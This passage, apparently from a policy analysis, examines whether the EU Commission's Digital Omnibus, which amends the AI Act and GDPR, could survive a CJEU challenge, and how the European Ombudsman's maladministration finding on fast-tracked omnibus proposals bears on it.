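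Lawmakers did less well in a case about road haulage, in which seven member states challenged a set of transport laws. The Court of Justice of the European Union announced in *The Court broadly confirms the validity of the Mobility Package* (2024) that it had upheld almost everything in them but annulled a requirement that lorries return to their company's base every eight weeks. Parliament and the Council had not shown that they had enough information to judge whether it was proportionate. According to the law firm Ellex, in *Major win for Lithuanian carriers at the CJEU*, the Court's Advocate General had noted that lawmakers did not assess the effects on the transport sector or the environment.

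The annulment did not permanently rule out the requirement. The transport workers' federation ETF, which supports it, argued in *CJEU verdict on return of vehicle greenlights letterbox companies* that the Court had objected only to the lack of information. ETF called on the Commission to supply the missing information and reinstate the requirement.

### How the Digital Omnibus would fare

If the Digital Omnibus were challenged, Parliament and the Council would have to defend it, and they could rely on more than the staff working document. The Court of Justice of the European Union looks at the information available when lawmakers adopt an act, so the IMCO study and the data protection authorities' opinions would count too. Critics who document the law's risks may therefore be making it easier to defend in court, provided that lawmakers take the warnings into account. In the firearms case,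 the Court said that institutions must be able to show they actually exercised their discretion and to set out the basic facts behind their choice.

The requirement of a "particular situation" is harder to apply. The August 2026 deadline would be a plausible reason for not doing an impact assessment of the AI proposal, though the Commission's stated reason was that there were no options to compare. The data proposal faced no such deadline. But the Court dealt with this requirement so briefly in 2019 that it is hard to say how much the requirement would matter.

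The haulage case shows that the Court can annul a single rule and leave the rest in force, so each important amendment needs enough evidence of its own. The postponement of the high-risk rules probably has enough. Lawmakers knew that the standards were late, and 77.5% of AI developers in one consultation had named the timetable as their main difficulty. They also had the original impact assessment and a short analysis of the effects on rights. The EU treaties allow about two months from publication for a direct challenge, and that period ended in October 2026 for the AI law, although national courts can still refer questions about its validity to the Court.

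The data proposal is more exposed to a legal challenge. The firearms and haulage rules placed burdens on the people and companies they regulated, whereas most of the Digital Omnibus reduces burdens, so a challenger would probably have to argue that the EU was weakening the fundamental right to data protection more than necessary. The Jacques Delors Centre thinks lawmakers would then have to show that options which better protected this right were not feasible.

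That is a stricter test than the one in the firearms case, where the Court said that a measure need not be the best available and would fail only if it was "manifestly inappropriate". But the think tank also relies on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which sets its own conditions for limiting rights, so the Court might well review a change to the GDPR more strictly than it reviewed a ban on certain rifles.

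The Council has removed the easiest target for a legal challenge by keeping the existing definition of personal data, unless Parliament brings the Commission's version back. The Council's text still includes the article on legitimate interest for AI training. The Commission has explained why companies want this article and which safeguards would apply, but it has not estimated how many people the article would affect or how well the safeguards would work.

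Parliament can still ask for an assessment of these points, as the Jacques Delors Centre urged in March 2026. If it does not and the Court later annuls the article, lawmakers could adopt it again with better evidence. By then, companies might already have relied on the article to train AI systems on personal data.

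## The Ombudsman's finding on the sustainability omnibus and how far it applies

The Court of Justice considers whether lawmakers knew enough when they voted, while the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, examines the Commission's conduct before the vote. She can investigate a complaint, inspect the Commission's files, question its officials and recommend changes. The Commission must respond to her recommendations with a detailed opinion, but it doesn't have to follow them. She cannot annul a law, order an impact assessment or delay a vote.

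The European Ombudsman doesn't judge the quality of the evidence for a proposal. Her *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules*, which sets out her main findings, leaves that question primarily to Parliament and the Council. Her finding of maladministration concerns procedure, so it is not evidence that the proposals themselves were bad policy.

### From complaint to finding

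On 18 April 2025, eight organisations complained to the Ombudsman about the sustainability omnibus. They included Anti-Slavery International, Friends of the Earth Europe and the environmental law group ClientEarth. The complaint concerned its changes to the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, under which large companies must look for and address human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains.

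The Commission had drawn on the original directive's impact assessment, which had supported a broad scope and firm duties. The complainants objected that if circumstances had changed so much that the directive needed cutting back before it even applied, the Commission should have gathered new evidence about those circumstances.

Anjinho opened an inquiry on 21 May 2025 and decided the case together with two others. ClientEarth and BirdLife had complained about a March 2024 proposal that loosened environmental conditions for farmers after widespread protests. EDRi, later a critic of the Digital Omnibus, and PICUM, which works for the rights of undocumented migrants, had complained about two November 2023 proposals against migrant smuggling. The Commission had not prepared an impact assessment for any of these proposals.

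The European Ombudsman made her recommendation on 25 November 2025 and announced it two days later, eight days after the Commission published the Digital Omnibus. In the announcement, *Ombudsman finds maladministration in how Commission prepared urgent legislative proposals*, she accepted that the Commission must be able to respond urgently but said it still had to meet minimum standards. The timing made it easy to connect her finding with the Digital Omnibus, although she had examined only older packages.

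The European Ombudsman listed several shortcomings, which amounted to maladministration "taken together". Not all of them concerned the sustainability omnibus:

- **Urgency.** The Commission had applied the undefined term "political urgency" to its leaders' changing priorities, to geopolitical trends and to farmers' protests. On so broad a reading, Anjinho wrote, anything could be urgent if the Commission's leadership decided that it was. She also noticed that the Commission described simplification as a "priority" on its website, and she did not accept that a priority is the same as an urgent matter.
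- **Records.** For the sustainability omnibus, the Commission could show her only an email in which a deputy secretary-general told departments to prepare a staff working document, without saying why. For the other two cases it produced no written record of the decision at all.
- **Late evidence.** The Commission published its analytical document on the farm proposal more than nine months after making the proposal, and seven months after it had become law. It published those on migrant smuggling after four and a half and five and a half months.
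- **Consultation.** In February 2025 the Commission held a two-day event on the sustainability omnibus. Most of those it invited came from industry, and it could not explain how it had chosen them. On the farm proposal, it consulted only the four main farming organisations.
- **Climate checks.** Under the European Climate Law, the Commission must check every legislative proposal against the EU's climate targets. Anjinho found no clear record that it had done so for the sustainability omnibus or the farm proposal.
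- **Time for departments.** The Commission's departments normally have ten working days to comment on a draft law. For the sustainability omnibus they had less than 24 hours, from a Friday evening to a Saturday evening, when even the fast-track procedure allows 48. The Commission replied that all of them had commented in time and that it had held a technical meeting on the Saturday morning. Anjinho was not convinced that all of them could contribute meaningfully, and she found no record of why the Commission had been in such a hurry.

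### Why non-binding rules still count

The Commission's main defence was that the Better Regulation rules are not law. The Guidelines state this and allow exemptions. The Commission sees them as tools that its departments should apply in proportion to the task.

The European Ombudsman agreed that the rules are not legally binding but thought the Commission drew the wrong conclusion from this. She relied on a 2005 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that an authority may not depart from its published rules of practice in a particular case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. An authority that does so may breach general principles of EU law, including the protection of legitimate expectations.

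She also argued that companies and campaigners lose the chance to influence a proposal before it reaches lawmakers if the Commission drops steps in its published procedure without a good explanation. They plan around that procedure and expect to see information about an initiative, comment on it and then read the assessment.

Under this reasoning, the Commission may still depart from the rules if its reasons are good enough. The 2005 judgment came from a dispute over cartel fines, and the Ombudsman's own decision extended it to the drafting of laws. That extension is sensible, since a published procedure would be of little use if the Commission could ignore it at will, but a court might not draw the same consequences.

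### The Commission's reply and its new rules

In its opinion, dated 18 February 2026, the European Commission maintained that there had been "objective reasons to act urgently" in all three cases. It said the sustainability omnibus was urgent because more large companies were due to report on the 2025 financial year and member states had to write the due diligence directive into national law by July 2026. An impact assessment takes over a year on average.

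It also argued that lawmakers had adopted the proposals or were close to doing so, and that this showed they considered the evidence sufficient. This argument is weak because lawmakers can pass a measure they badly want even when the evidence is thin. The complainants in the smuggling case also pointed out that Parliament had thought it necessary to carry out its own substitute impact assessments.

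The Commission promised that departments would have to request derogations early and justify them in detail, and that it would record its decisions and explain them in the memorandum to each proposal. It also promised to give reasons whenever departments had less than 48 hours to comment. ClientEarth complained that the Commission had still not committed to reserving derogations for truly exceptional cases.

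More detail followed on 28 April 2026 in the European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), a policy paper (COM(2026) 380) announcing changes to the Better Regulation rules. The Commission said that it would apply the new approach immediately, though gradually, until it had revised the Guidelines and the Toolbox. In deciding whether something is urgent, it will consider four things:

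- whether a shock or crisis exists or is expected;
- what could happen without immediate action;
- legal deadlines;
- a "political context creating a need for urgent action".

For urgent proposals with significant effects, the Commission will now prepare an impact assessment "where feasible", and the Regulatory Scrutiny Board will review it. The responsible Commissioner may excuse a proposal from this only in exceptional circumstances. The analytical document is then still due within three months, but it must now define the problem, explain the chosen approach and assess the main effects, including costs and benefits.

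Under these tests, the Commission could probably have called the AI proposal urgent because of the August 2026 deadline. For the data proposal, it would have had to rely mostly on the political context.

### The closing decision

The European Ombudsman closed the three cases on 23 June 2026 without withdrawing her finding. She called the Commission's reply constructive overall but too general for her to tell whether it would solve the problems. Two days later, in *Urgent decision-making procedures need further monitoring, says Ombudswoman* (2026), she warned that urgent procedures could become the prevalent way of making EU law if the Commission did not define urgency clearly.

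The "political context" test worried the Ombudsman most, because the Commission could use it to treat its own political priorities as urgent. She also saw a gap in the promised records. The new procedure seems to cover requests from departments, but in the cases she examined, the instruction to skip the assessment came from the top of the Commission. The complainants were also concerned that the Commissioner for simplification grants the derogations, and that the rules name nobody else to decide when that Commissioner is also responsible for the proposal.

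The Commission now intends to consult mainly through calls for evidence when it is in a hurry. Anjinho thinks people should also be able to comment on its preferred options once it has worked them out. She also asked whether "reality checks", meetings where the Commission learns how rules work in practice, give all sides a balanced hearing.

ClientEarth's *Ombudswoman keeps heat on Commission over fast-tracked rollback agenda* (2026) welcomed the decision as a significant victory but made it sound harsher than it was. The press release said Anjinho had made clear that reality checks are structurally imbalanced in favour of big lobbies, but she wrote in the decision only that it was unclear whether they allow balanced representation.

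The Ombudsman will return to the matter when the Commission has revised its rules and applied them, and she will rely on future complaints to monitor it. In the meantime, she presented her findings to Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee on 28 September (Anjinho, 2026, *Ombudsman findings regarding urgent decision making and better regulation*). *EP JURI debate about EU regulatory fitness and subsidiarity and proportionality* (European Ombudsman, 2026) connects the session, which included questions from members, with a parliamentary report on law-making in 2025 and 2026.

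### Does the finding cover the Digital Omnibus?

Critics often treat the omnibuses as a single practice. ClientEarth, for example, says the Commission made a series of ten omnibus proposals without prior impact assessments, "in clear breach" of its rules. The Digital Omnibus belongs to that series, but the Ombudsman examined only the first package, which differs from the Digital Omnibus in several ways.

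| | Sustainability omnibus | Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason for having no impact assessment | Urgency | Technical amendments with no options to compare |
| Would the rules normally require one? | Yes, and the Commission did not dispute it | The Commission says no, its critics say yes |
| Derogation | The only record is an email without reasons | The Commission claims none |
| Supporting paper | Came out with the proposal | Came out with the proposals |
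| Consultation | An event with mostly industry guests, and earlier exercises on simplification and reporting in general | An open four-week call on the whole package, various meetings, and three consultations on other initiatives |
| Approaching deadline | Reporting on the 2025 financial year | High-risk AI duties in August 2026, but nothing comparable for the GDPR |

The second row matters most. In all three of the Ombudsman's cases, everyone agreed that the proposals would normally have needed an impact assessment, so she could go straight to the Commission's justification for not preparing one. With the Digital Omnibus, the parties disagree about whether the requirement applied at all. She did not decide that question in these cases, so critics cannot rely on them to settle it.

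Prompt publication of the supporting paper, however, does not distinguish the Digital Omnibus from the sustainability omnibus. The Commission published the paper on that package just as promptly, and the Ombudsman still found fault with how it had prepared the package.

The closest parallel is the smuggling case. The Commission had written that it had little or no choice about what to propose, because Europol, the EU's police agency, urgently needed better means to support national forces. The European Ombudsman objected that the Commission had not explained how urgency would limit its options. The Commission had given no reason for the second smuggling proposal. It did give reasons for the Digital Omnibus in both memoranda, but they were short. It said there were no options to compare, but did not go through the amendments to show why. An Ombudsman who wanted a fuller explanation in the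 smuggling case might well want one here.

### Which criticisms carry over

The objection to letting the Commission judge its own exemptions also applies to the Digital Omnibus, and in one respect it is stronger. A claim of urgency requires a derogation and an analytical document, but the Commission needed neither once it had decided that the Digital Omnibus required no assessment. However, outsiders can check a claim that there was no real choice more easily than a claim of urgency.

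The Ombudsman's remedies would not have made much difference either. She asked the Commission to define urgency, record its derogations and explain them. The Commission could have done all of this and still published the Digital Omnibus as it did, because it had not claimed that the proposal was urgent.

ClientEarth's *Reply to the call for evidence on Better Regulation* (2026) cites a count by Parliament's research service in which 62 of 80 proposals since December 2024 lacked an impact assessment. Only 25 of the 62 had, or were going to have, a staff working document as a substitute. Responding to these figures, Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis explained that a proposal may lack an assessment because it is urgent, has no significant effects or involves no policy choice. The public could more easily predict when the last two reasons would apply if the Commission explained, for each proposal,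 why they did.

The criticism of unbalanced consultation applies only partly to the Digital Omnibus. The Commission chose whom to invite for the sustainability omnibus, but anyone could answer its call for evidence on the Digital Omnibus, so the large share of replies from business reflects who chose to respond. The call was also about the package itself, while the earlier consultations on the sustainability omnibus had covered simplification and reporting so generally that some people may not have realised what was at stake.

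But Anjinho's later doubt about calls for evidence applies fully to the Digital Omnibus. By deciding that the proposal did not need an impact assessment, the Commission also exempted itself from holding a full public consultation.

The Ombudsman also wrote that when the Commission relies on an old impact assessment, it should explain whether the results are still valid or how it has updated them. This remark fits the AI proposal, for which the Commission relied partly on the AI Act's original assessment.

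The criticism that departments were rushed may or may not apply to the Digital Omnibus, depending on how long they had to comment on it. The single day they had for the sustainability omnibus doesn't show how long they had for this one. If the Commission did use its fast-track procedure again, it must have treated the package as urgent internally, although it did not give urgency as its reason for omitting the impact assessment. The climate check is legally required for every proposal, whatever the reason for omitting an impact assessment.

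### "Targeted initiatives"

In its April 2026 paper, the European Commission also introduced a distinction between major proposals and "targeted initiatives", defined as those that "do not significantly alter the policy objectives of existing legislation" and aim to make it more effective and efficient. The Commission had described the Digital Omnibus in similar terms, so critics have reason to ask whether it is turning that defence into a general rule.

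The Commission argues that the change will produce more assessments. It wants them to be shorter and to focus on the most important effects, so that staff can assess more proposals. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board would also see drafts that now bypass it. For targeted initiatives, the Board would make recommendations instead of giving a positive or negative opinion. In August, the Commission repeated that it intended to prepare more assessments when it answered an open letter from over 60 groups, according to EEB's *Commission reply on Better Regulation offers little reassurance to civil society* (2026).

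On this account, a future proposal like the Digital Omnibus would get more scrutiny than the Digital Omnibus did. The Board would review at least a short assessment of it, and might ask why the Commission had considered only one definition of personal data. But the Board could not send the draft back with a negative opinion.

Critics are less hopeful. The complainants fear that the Commission will write more assessments but leave out more effects, including those on fundamental rights. ClientEarth welcomed the renewed commitment to assess and consult but warned that the exemptions for urgency were still broad and unclear. *The Commission wants Better Regulation, but for whom?* (2026), by the EEB, a network of environmental groups, warns of a risk of "entrenching political shortcuts". The Good Lobby, which campaigns on EU law-making, said that documenting a shortcut afterwards does not prevent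 it.

The definition gives some support to these worries because it depends on a law's objectives and leaves out the size of the effects. The Commission could narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data, or postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties by 16 months, and still say that the law's objectives were unchanged. Yet either change could affect a great many people.

The European Ombudsman has not taken a final position on the new category of targeted initiatives, because the Commission has not explained how the requirements for them would differ. Much will depend on how the revised Guidelines treat proposals with no real choice between options. In the April paper, the Commission noted that not every proposal needs an impact assessment and referred to the existing Toolbox. If it keeps that exemption unchanged, it could call a proposal targeted, say there were no options to compare, and again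 publish no assessment.
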